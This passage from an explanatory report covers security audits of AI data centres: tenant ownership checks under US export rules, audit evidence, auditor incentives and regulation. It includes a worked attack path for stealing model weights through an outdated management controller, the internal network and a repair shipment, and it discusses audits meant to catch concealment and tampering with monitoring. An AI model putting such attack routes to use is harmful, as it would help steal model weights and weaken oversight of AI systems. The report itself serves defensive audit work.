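| Who is the customer? | A registered Singapore company | The same company, formed eight months ago with one dollar of capital |
| Who signed the contract? | A Singapore resident with a genuine passport | A professional who is also a director of 140 other companies |
| Who owns the company? | A company in the British Virgin Islands | A software company in Shenzhen, through the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands |
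| Is anyone on a restricted list? | No | No |
| Where does the money come from? | A Singapore bank account | The Shenzhen company, which fills the account before each bill |
| Does the rental need a licence? | Apparently not | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

Every document in the reseller's file is genuine, so a better test for forged passports would not have helped. Singapore requires each company to have at least one director who lives there, and a foreign owner can legally hire one. The Shenzhen company is not on any list, so screening would not have helped either. The rental is subject to the rule because of where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

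Tracing ownership takes persistence because the public cannot freely search shareholder records in some offshore centres. The reseller can require certified shareholder registers for every company in the chain as a condition of the contract. The auditor can also start with possible parent companies and look for links to the tenant. For example, a listed Chinese company may name its foreign subsidiaries in its annual report, and a former employee's online profile may mention its Singapore office.

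A tenant's finances are often the best clue to who is behind it. A company with one dollar of capital can't pay $4.3 million a month from its own resources, so somebody else must be financing it. The backer may be innocent, such as an American venture capital fund, but the reseller should have asked who it was.

The result would be different if the owner were a Chinese citizen who had moved to Singapore and ran the company from there. The headquarters would be in Singapore, and the company would have no Chinese parent. Nationality alone does not trigger the rule, so an operator that rejected every customer with a Chinese name would be discriminating and still not meeting the rule's requirements. The auditor would still need to check that the business is really run from Singapore, since a registration certificate shows only where a company was formed.

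The reseller may refuse to give the operator its client list, fearing that the operator will approach the clients directly. An independent auditor could examine the list and tell the operator only which clients are restricted and how much computing they use. It is unclear whether BIS would accept the auditor's statement in place of the records it expects suppliers to keep, so the operator should ask BIS before relying on it.

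If the Singapore company was already renting the accelerators before 19 November, the licence has to be in place by 17 February 2027. If it started renting them in December, there is no transition period.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, is much harder to assess than the fictional case, where the ownership chain leads to a clear answer. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and then bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade export controls, and the Singapore police confirmed that they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion.

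The case drew more attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

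The Entity List decision is an official finding, but it requires less proof than a criminal conviction. A committee of US agencies can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. The accounts of spying and diversion remain allegations, and Huang's resignation does not prove either of them.

The allegation that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China could mean that the chips were shipped there without a licence, which would have been illegal throughout. It could also mean that they stayed in South-East Asia and were rented to Chinese companies, which would fall into the disputed period before November 2026.

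Megaspeed's separation from its former parent shows the limits of ownership tracing. A company that has left a Chinese group may have no Chinese parent on paper, whether or not the separation was real. An auditor would look for signs that it was not, such as a buyer who borrowed the purchase price from the former parent, managers who still work for both companies, or one Chinese customer that rents nearly all the capacity. Any of these may have an innocent explanation, so an operator should ask about them before treating the company as restricted.

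The size of the orders was another reason to ask questions. A young company that buys $2 billion of hardware should be able to show where the money came from and who will use the machines. If it can't, the supplier has a reason to delay the sale, even without proof of a Chinese owner.

### Testing the checks

The best evidence on how identity checks work in practice comes from an experiment on firms that set up companies for clients. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They asked each firm for help setting up a company confidentially. International standards required the firms to identify their clients, and the researchers recorded which documents each firm requested.

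The researchers varied the emails at random. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others had profiles that suggested a risk of corruption. A third group came from countries that many firms would associate with terrorism and said they worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and others offered extra money to avoid them. Because the emails were assigned at random, differences in the replies were probably due to the wording rather than the firms.

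Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. An untraceable company was more than three times as hard to obtain in a tax haven as in rich countries such as the US and the UK. Many firms also missed obvious warning signs. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more careful, but offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

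The experiment measured replies to an email, not completed sales, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Large data-centre rentals also involve more negotiation than forming a shell company. But the results are still relevant. A tenant may present companies that were formed without proper checks, so an operator cannot assume that a registrar has identified the owner. Salespeople who earn commission on multimillion-dollar contracts are also similarly tempted to ask fewer questions.

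The auditor can start with the customer files, checking all of those for tenants and reseller clients above the size threshold, since there are few of them, and a random sample of those for smaller tenants. If a site has 400 smaller tenants and the operator has misidentified 20 of them, a sample of 56 files has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. The auditor should also look for small tenants that share an address, a director or a bank account, because together they may exceed the threshold.

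For the largest tenants, the auditor repeats the ownership search from scratch. The person searching should not see the operator's conclusion, because it might influence the result. If the two searches disagree, the auditor finds out whether the operator made a mistake or the owner changed after the original check. The auditor can use the recent Entity List decision on Megaspeed to test how well the operator watches for changes. The auditor can look up when the screening system received Megaspeed's name, when it compared the name with existing customers, and who reviewed any match.

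Test applications show what staff do when they don't know anyone is watching. Following the experiment's design, the auditor could submit one application from an ordinary company, a second from a company with a hidden parent in an embargoed country, and a third with the same ownership as the second that offers 20% above the normal price for a quick start. The operator should ask harder questions about the second application than the first, and should question the third as hard as the second despite the higher price. The auditor should send similar applications to the reseller.

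These tests need written permission from a senior manager and careful legal advice. The auditor should withdraw before receiving access to any machines, and should use real companies formed for the purpose, because using a forged passport or a stolen identity could be a crime. Avoiding forgeries limits what the tests can show about whether an operator would detect them. An operator can reduce the risk of accepting forged documents by confirming identities directly with official registers, where the law allows it, and by meeting the managers of its largest customers.

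A few successful tests are weak evidence that an operator's checks work. If the operator rejects all ten suspicious test applications, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A rejected customer can also try elsewhere. If each of 30 providers had an independent 5% chance of accepting the same front company, there would be a 79% chance that at least one would accept it.

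If providers shared the names of customers they rejected, those customers would find it harder to sign up elsewhere, but an honest company could also lose access to every provider because of one bad match. Providers should include the reason for each rejection in any shared list and let the customer challenge it. They do not need to share copies of passports.

The auditor should also check what happened to suspicious applications. If the compliance team rejected a tenant and a sales director later admitted it without resolving the team's concerns, the control failed, even if the customer file is complete.

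## How auditors judge whether security is adequate

After weeks of testing, the auditor has a file of attempted break-ins, missing serial numbers, guard response times and ownership records, and has to decide what they amount to. Clients usually want to know whether security is "adequate", but the word can mean any of the following:

- The control exists.
- The control works when someone tests it.
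- The control worked all year.
- The whole site would stop the attacker named in its security target.

A rule at the example site requires staff to install every security update for the baseboard management controllers within 14 days. This control exists if there is a procedure and someone is responsible for it. It works if a new update reaches the controllers on time, and it worked all year if the records show that every earlier update did too. Even a control that meets all these conditions would not stop a thief from carrying out a disk.

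### What each kind of evidence shows

Data centre customers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, according to Pierce (2026) in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date, so an operator could write a sound update procedure the week before and never follow it. A Type 2 report covers tests over a period that can be as short as three months, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. A report on January to March is no evidence about November, so customers should check the dates.

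A SOC 2 report contains management's statement that the controls are suitable, the accountant's opinion, and the accountant's tests with their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An accountant can give a favourable opinion despite a few failed tests, so a careful customer also reads the results. Outsiders often can't read the report, because the rules restrict its circulation beyond parties such as customers and regulators (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017).

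An ISO/IEC 27001 certifier checks only a sample of controls. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. In a live attack exercise, hired attackers try to reach a target such as the checkpoint storage by any permitted route.

| Evidence | Control exists | Control works | Worked all year | Site would stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Yes, for the sample checked | Partly | Partly | No |
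| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Yes, on one date | No | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Yes | Yes, for the controls tested | Only for the months covered | No |
| Live attack exercise | Only for controls the attackers met | Yes, on that day | No | Partly |

A live attack exercise gets only a "partly" in the last column because, as with any penetration test, a failed attack proves little.

Even a Type 2 report depends on samples. If guards skipped the nightly camera check on 18 nights of the year, an auditor who looked at 25 random nights would have a 27% chance of missing every lapse.

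Auditors must also consider how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence. To find out how fast the guards respond, they can ask the head of security, watch a planned drill, read the alarm logs or open a door unannounced at 3 a.m. The response times they find will probably be longer with each successive method. Documents are also limited as evidence because they can accurately describe a poor control. When the US investigative newsroom ProPublica asked in 2025 about the security plan for a Microsoft cloud service, the assessor Kratos replied that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately".

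A site auditor can give the final opinion in one of four forms borrowed from financial auditing. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found no important exception. A qualified opinion is favourable except on a stated point, such as a reseller's client list that the auditor could not see. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong, for instance because the auditor found a working route to the weights. A disclaimer means the auditor lacked the evidence to give an opinion.

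An operator with something to hide could keep the auditor out to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. Under that rule, an auditor at the example site would count a refusal to allow testing of the management network as a failed test.

### How sure the auditor is

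An auditor's opinion is more useful if readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of one AI system from outside, with some internal documents | Tests of the system, and staff statements taken largely on trust | Any deliberate concealment |
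| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of several systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Direct tests, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including major decisions as managers make them | Continuous monitoring and detailed records of computing use | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
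| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, plus inspections at short notice | Proof from hardware and tamper-evident logs, checked by several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

The assurance levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's security. An auditor could be highly confident that a site's protection is very poor. A site audit should therefore rate security and assurance separately, as in "SL3, with moderate assurance".

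An annual audit of the example site, with its live tests and samples, would be close to AAL-2. That level is reasonable for detecting weaknesses that outsiders could exploit, because the operator usually wants to find them too. It is less suitable for detecting diversion, because the operator may be the culprit and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. That part of the audit needs some methods from the higher levels, such as unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for chips.

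In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They compared AAL-4 to arms-control verification, in which each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. An audit at that level would need logs that nobody can secretly alter, chips that can prove what they have computed, and laboratories that take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Much of this technology is not ready. The audit would also need several teams that share no staff or tools, and probably a government to give them access to secret information.

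That date looks optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips that meter their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If AAL-4 depended on such chips, it could not become routine before late 2031, although a single new site might have them earlier.

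### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Operators usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing next year's contract if they write a harsh report. The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat.

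Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, less than it generally cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

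The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and changed the arrangement in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

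The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit at 73% of plants, while the engineers found such readings at 19%.

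Across all pollutants, 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new arrangement reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest firms. Plants under the new arrangement, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, and auditors still reported too many plants as just below the particulate limit.

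Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Three differences matter for AI clusters:

- A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same instruments. It can also recheck a firmware version, a serial number or a guard's response time, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a state could break in.
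- More than 30 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat. Few firms can test an AI cluster, so random assignment would often mean choosing among two or three.
- Gujarat's regulator punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. Operators have less reason to improve if nobody acts on the auditor's report.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors' incentives can distort even simple measurements, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at a data centre. The distortion could be larger there, because judgements are easier to skew than numbers. To reduce it, operators of large clusters could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and have another team repeat a fifth of the measurable tests.

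In the meantime, a very low price is a warning sign. An auditor who charged $20,000 to examine the example site could barely pay for the 490 hours of checking serial numbers, let alone an attack exercise.

Brundage and colleagues also want payment that does not depend on the audit's results, a strict separation between audits and consulting, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence, but that limit may be too strict for AI, where there are few clients. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of a company help with narrow technical questions, but not lead its audit.

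### Certification failures in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case involves FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. In March 2026, ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had approved Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data, despite its own reviewers' doubts. Since 2020, the reviewers had been asking for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. In late 2024, an internal report still recorded a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the service anyway, largely because many agencies were already using it.

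Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute but says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements. The case shows that the assessment failed, but not that the service was insecure or that anyone broke in through the undocumented parts.

Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessors, as FedRAMP's rules allow. According to a former reviewer, two of these firms privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because assessors might not want to put criticism in an official report. One of the firms, Kratos, stands by its official assessment. The warnings gave the government useful information that customers relying on the official reports would not have seen.

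A similar problem could arise at a cluster. Once a developer has installed 70,000 accelerators and started training, a failed audit becomes very expensive, and everyone involved has a reason to accept partial answers. The main audit should therefore take place before valuable weights arrive. Any provisional approval should have an expiry date.

Another case is less certain. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sending customers to auditors who approved it without proper checks (IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026)). Delve denied this and blamed a smear campaign based on stolen data. Its chief executive admitted the company "grew too fast" and offered customers free new audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks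 silence on allegations against startup Delve*.

These reports do not establish fraud. But in response to the accusations, Delve itself said that it gives auditors access to customers' compliance information and that customers can choose an auditor from its network, according to The American Bazaar. Auditors in that network may depend on Delve for referrals, which would give them a reason not to question the evidence it supplies.

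US prosecutors have also charged a former Accenture employee with misleading federal agencies about a cloud platform's security. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture, which faces no charges, says it reported the matter itself.

### Competence and access

An honest auditor can still miss faults. An independent body could measure how often this happens by planting harmless ones, such as an outdated firmware version on a spare server or a false entry in the chip register. An auditor who found seven out of ten would probably miss many real faults too. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and someone would have to remove them afterwards.

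When several specialist firms share an audit, Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole result. They cite evidence from financial auditing that quality improves when the lead auditor must personally sign the findings. At a cluster, the lead auditor would also have to connect the specialists' results, since a penetration tester may not know that a tenant's ownership records are incomplete.

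Auditors have more trouble getting access on a shared site because the operator can't give them access to everything. The developer controls its own storage, and the reseller holds its client list, so operators should write audit rights into their contracts before tenants move in. Auditors need to keep some plans secret, especially the date of a surprise drill and the serial numbers chosen for a sample.

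### How often to audit

If a fault arises at a random time and the auditor never misses one, an annual audit will find it after six months on average. If each audit has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, the average delay is 18 months. A fault that lasts only 30 days has an 8% chance of being present on the day of an annual test, although the logs may reveal it later.

More frequent visits shorten the wait, but their timing matters:

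| Schedule | Average wait if every check finds the fault |
|---|---|
| One visit a year on a fixed date | 6 months |
| One visit each quarter on a fixed date | 1.5 months |
| One visit each quarter on a random day | 1.75 months |
| Visits at completely random times, averaging four a year | 3 months |
| Automated check every day | 12 hours |

Completely random visits do worse than quarterly ones because some fall close together and leave long gaps between others. Visiting on a random day in each quarter is better, since it adds only about a week to the average wait for the next visit and still makes it hard for a site to prepare. In Gujarat, plants knew when the ordinary auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A data centre that knew the date could put its best guards on duty or wait until after the audit to move a suspicious server.

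Automated monitoring is best for faults that software can recognise, such as an outdated controller or a new route into the management network. It won't detect that guards have stopped checking badges or that a tenant's owner is a front for someone else. An intruder who controls the monitoring system can also make it report no faults, so someone has to test it by creating a harmless one.

Some changes should trigger an immediate review, regardless of the audit schedule. At the example site, these would include a new tenant above the size threshold, a change in a major tenant's ownership, a new management network, and the arrival of a much more valuable model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should state the conditions it depends on and become invalid when they change. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count, and that auditors could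 overreact to small ones. These reviews also rely on the operator to report changes. A regulator could compare the operator's reports with power use and chip deliveries to find unreported changes.

For a large cluster, a sensible schedule would be daily automated checks, a short surprise visit on a random day each quarter, a full audit every year, and extra reviews after major changes. Each surprise visit could test something different, such as the guards one quarter and the customer files the next.

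### A verdict on the example site

After a full audit, the auditor of the example site has four findings:

- One of the 12,500 management controllers lacks a security update.
- Forty accelerators are missing, and nobody can explain why.
- Nobody knows who owns one large tenant, which rents floor space from the operator and 300 bare-metal servers through the reseller.
- The guards take 400 seconds to respond at night, not the 300 seconds in the site's plan.

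The checklist has 200 equally weighted items and a pass mark of 95%. Even if each finding counts as a complete failure of one item, the site scores 196 out of 200, or 98%, and passes. It would score higher if the checklist tolerated small error rates, because the operator has updated 99.99% of its controllers, can account for 99.96% of its accelerators, and knows who owns all but one of its roughly 400 tenants.

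Now suppose that the site claims SL4, so the auditor has to consider an OC4 attacker with state support and up to $10 million. At $2 per accelerator-hour, renting the 300 servers costs about $3.5 million a month, which such an attacker could afford for nearly three months. The auditor looks for a complete route from that tenant to the developer's model:

1. The tenant has full control of its rented servers, and one of them contains the outdated controller. A known flaw lets the tenant take over the controller from the server's own operating system.
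2. The controller connects to the management network. From there, the auditor reaches the developer's checkpoint storage in a test and leaves a marker file.
3. The tenant copies the weights to a rented server, then to a disk in its own equipment. This traffic stays inside the building, so the site's limit on outgoing data does not apply.
4. The tenant sends the equipment out for repair with the disk inside.

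The 40 missing accelerators are worth about $1 million. Their absence could be a clerical error, but it could also mean that hardware can leave the site without a proper check, which would matter more than the money. The auditor tests this by trying to take a marked disk out in a repair shipment, and the guards let it through.

The slow guards make another route possible. The developer's racks now stand in a steel cage that takes 200 seconds to cut open. The tenant's technician has a valid badge and can reach the cage without setting off an alarm. Once the cage alarm goes off, the technician could cut through and connect a device to the management network in 320 seconds, including 120 seconds at the rack. Guards who arrive after 300 seconds would get there 20 seconds before the technician finished, but guards who take 400 seconds would be 80 seconds too late.

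The auditor gives an adverse opinion on the SL4 claim because the tests show a working route for the kind of attacker the site claims to stop. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI systems, where components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

This reasoning also helps the operator decide what to repair. Updating the controller would close the route only until someone finds another flaw. Blocking all traffic from the management network to the checkpoint storage would protect the model from any tenant that takes over a controller. But the operator would still have to fix the problem with the guards, because the technician could go straight to the racks.

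The same four findings could lead to a different verdict. The outdated controller might be in an unplugged spare server, and the repairer might confirm that it has the 40 accelerators. The mysterious tenant might rent only a few hours of computing at a time, with no badge and no access to bare metal. The developer's disks and rack connections might be useless to an intruder without keys stored elsewhere. The checklist score would still be 98%, but the auditor might find no complete route to the model.

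Attack paths are a good way to judge the risk of theft, but one of the findings could be serious by itself because the operator also has legal duties. The tenant's 2,400 rented H100s total about 38 million TPP, more than three times the BIS threshold. If the site is outside the US and the tenant's hidden parent is in China, the operator may be supplying a restricted company without a licence, even if the tenant never attacks anyone.

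### Fixed checklists or judgement by outcome

Despite this example, checklists have advantages. Two auditors using the same list should get similar results, so customers can compare sites. Junior staff can check many of the items, and an operator knows in advance what it has to build. A regulator can enforce a rule such as "install updates within 14 days" more easily than a duty to stop attacks by a capable state. Checklists also leave less room for an auditor to favour a client, and another team can repeat the checks, as in Gujarat.

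The dispute over GCC High shows the problem with vague requirements. A Microsoft official complained that "there was always something missing because there was no standard" for the diagrams. FedRAMP's reviewers replied, in effect, that Amazon and Google had routinely provided the same detail and that FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template. Whoever was right, a precise written requirement at the start would have made it harder for the two sides to argue for years.

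Checklists fail when operators work towards the score instead of security. They also go out of date quickly, and they can penalise an operator that uses a better method than the one listed. Judging by outcome avoids these problems because the auditor asks whether an attack would succeed, whatever defences the operator uses. But the answer depends heavily on the attack team's skill. An imaginative auditor can also think of an alarming attack on almost any site, and an operator could reasonably object to failing because of an attack that nobody has shown would work.

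To keep such judgements fair, the auditor should agree on the attacker, the targets and the definition of success before testing begins, but should be free to choose the methods. The report should state which steps of an attack path the auditor tested and which it assumed. As Brundage and colleagues recommend, the operator should have a chance to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded.

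The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to use the checklist as a minimum and the attack exercise as a separate test, so that a high score on one can't compensate for failing the other. Some checklist items should be compulsory whatever the total score, such as separating tenants from the management network and knowing who owns every major tenant.

Alternatively, the operator can write a security case, an argument that its controls would stop the named attacker, with evidence for each step. The auditor looks for flaws in the argument. This suits unusual designs that a standard checklist would not fit, but writing a security case takes skill and challenging one takes more, so it makes most sense for sites that claim SL3 or above.

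Attack exercises can also improve the checklist. If auditors at several sites get in through outdated controllers on rented servers, next year's checklist can require operators to check the controller before each new tenant arrives. Smaller operators would then benefit from exercises they could not afford to commission themselves.

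## What regulators require and how they enforce it

An adverse audit opinion has little effect unless someone acts on it. Customers can leave and insurers can raise their prices, but only a government can compel an operator to accept an audit and punish it for ignoring the result. Existing rules differ in whom they cover, whether they address computer systems, the building or the customers, who checks, how often, and what happens when an operator fails. The United States had the scheme closest to a full site audit, but BIS abolished it in November 2026 without ever enforcing its main security conditions.

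### The Data Center Validated End-User programme

When the programme began in 2024, it had few fixed requirements. When BIS approved a foreign data centre to receive controlled chips, it sent a letter setting conditions for that site. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the conditions could include new physical and computer security, limits on the computing power supplied to countries of concern, and a ban on access by anyone working for a listed party. Applicants had to agree in advance to on-site reviews by US officials, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Government Eases Export Control Restrictions for AI Chips*. BIS could also ask the host country's government for assurances.

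The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a detailed list of conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. Companies headquartered in the US or a listed ally could apply for "universal" status, which covered sites in most of the world. Other companies could apply for "national" status, one country at a time.

| Part | Main conditions | Who would have checked |
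|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, plus nine more; controlled model weights on dedicated machines; limits on outgoing data | An outside assessor each year for the NIST controls; BIS for the rest |
| Building and staff | No windows in server areas; a constant guard patrol, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response; staff vetting; an insider-threat programme | Partly the assessor, partly BIS |
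| Accelerators | A security plan for shipments; reports of theft within 30 days; verifiable disposal; a count of chips twice a year | BIS |
| Customers | Continuing checks on users; for national companies, a customer list twice a year | BIS |

The assessor had to be FedRAMP-accredited and to have already certified a FedRAMP High cloud service. One of the nine extra controls calls for attempts to get past a building's physical defences, so the assessor would have examined physical security as well as computers. But the annual attestation covered only the NIST controls. BIS would have had to check the chip counts and customer records itself, and the rule set no fixed interval for its on-site reviews.

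The limit on outgoing data was stricter than it looks, because almost every commercial service would have needed special access arrangements. If an interface's normal output would let someone copy the weights within six months, the rule allowed access only through a narrow, closely reviewed connection. For the trillion-parameter model used earlier, this would apply to any interface faster than about 0.5 megabits per second, which can serve only about 320 people receiving 50 tokens per second each.

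The condition on guards was looser, since its 15-minute limit is too slow to stop the intruder in the earlier example.

Customer checks were weaker for universal companies, which did not have to send BIS their customer lists. National applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips stayed in the approved country, for instance by measuring signal delay.

BIS could punish a failure by revoking a company's status in one country or worldwide, or by denying it licences and further chips. These penalties could cost a growing company far more than a fine. A national company could have installed about 1.58 billion TPP in one country by the end of 2025, roughly as much as the example site, and more than three times that by 2027. The threat would have been weaker against an operator that already had all the chips it wanted. Joining the programme was also voluntary, since a data centre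 could seek chips through ordinary export licences instead.

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The main security conditions would have applied only from 15 January 2026. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

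The security conditions were law for 18 months but were never enforced, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. The November 2026 rule on remote access removed them along with the data-centre programme but kept the general validated end-user programme, according to National Law Review. The general programme covers approved users in China and India and is no substitute for an annual security audit.

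Other export policies still mention security but offer little evidence of how officials check it. The January 2026 policy on chips for China requires the buyer to show "sufficient security procedures", but the independent testing BIS requires covers the chip's performance, not the buyer's site.

In May 2025 the US also agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced chips. Mondaq reports that the agreements included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include annual audits, who would carry them out, or what would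 happen if a company failed one.

### Laws aimed at developers

Illinois comes closest to requiring audits of AI companies, but the annual audits under its SB 315 cover developers rather than data centres. An auditor might ask how a developer protects its model weights, but would have no clear reason to inspect the loading dock of a data centre the developer rents or the client list of a company that resells computing power.

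California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would have auditors register with a state agency, which would also accept complaints about them. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. Neither bill would give an auditor automatic access to a data centre.

A separate California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws apply to developers, and neither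 requires an annual site audit.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must state which attackers, including insiders, it aims to stop, and introduce adequate measures against them. These include simulating attacks on its defences and keeping an inventory of where it stores the model's weights.

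The EU AI Act's security duties apply to data centres indirectly, because a developer that rents accelerators has to obtain enough protection from the data centre's operator to meet its own duty. The European Commission can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require an annual outside audit, and its security duties don't include checking the identities of the data centre's other tenants.

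### Laws aimed at data centres

The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, applies to companies that provide data-centre services. It covers computer systems and their physical surroundings, and lets national authorities carry out on-site inspections, random checks and regular security audits of the most important providers. The maximum fine for these providers must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not require annual audits. It also does not treat a company's private data centre as a data-centre service, so a developer that trains its own models in its own building could fall outside this part of the law.

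The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would close some of that gap through its 10-megawatt threshold for enterprise sites. As introduced, it would give the communications regulator, Ofcom, day-to-day supervision of data centres. Ofcom could inspect a site or appoint someone else to do so, and the most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill focuses on keeping services secure and available, so export law would still govern checks on whether a tenant has a hidden Chinese parent.

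Malaysia plans a narrower requirement. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could help an inspector find missing accelerators, but they would not show whether a site can keep out an intruder.

Some US developers have made voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord applies to companies rather than sites, so the external auditor would examine a rented data centre only if the company included it. A company that broke its promise might be embarrassed but would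 not face a legal penalty.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the duty | Parts covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End-User programme | Abolished | Approved chip owners and operators | Computers, building, customers | Annual for NIST controls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Developer | Frontier models | Annual |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Protection of weights | No annual audit |
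| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Developer | Developer's safety framework | No annual audit |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developer | Computers and building | No annual audit |
| EU NIS2 Directive | In force | Data-centre provider | Computers and building | No fixed annual interval |
| UK Bill | Before Parliament | Data-centre operator | Computers and building | At the regulator's discretion |
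| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Internal controls | External auditor |

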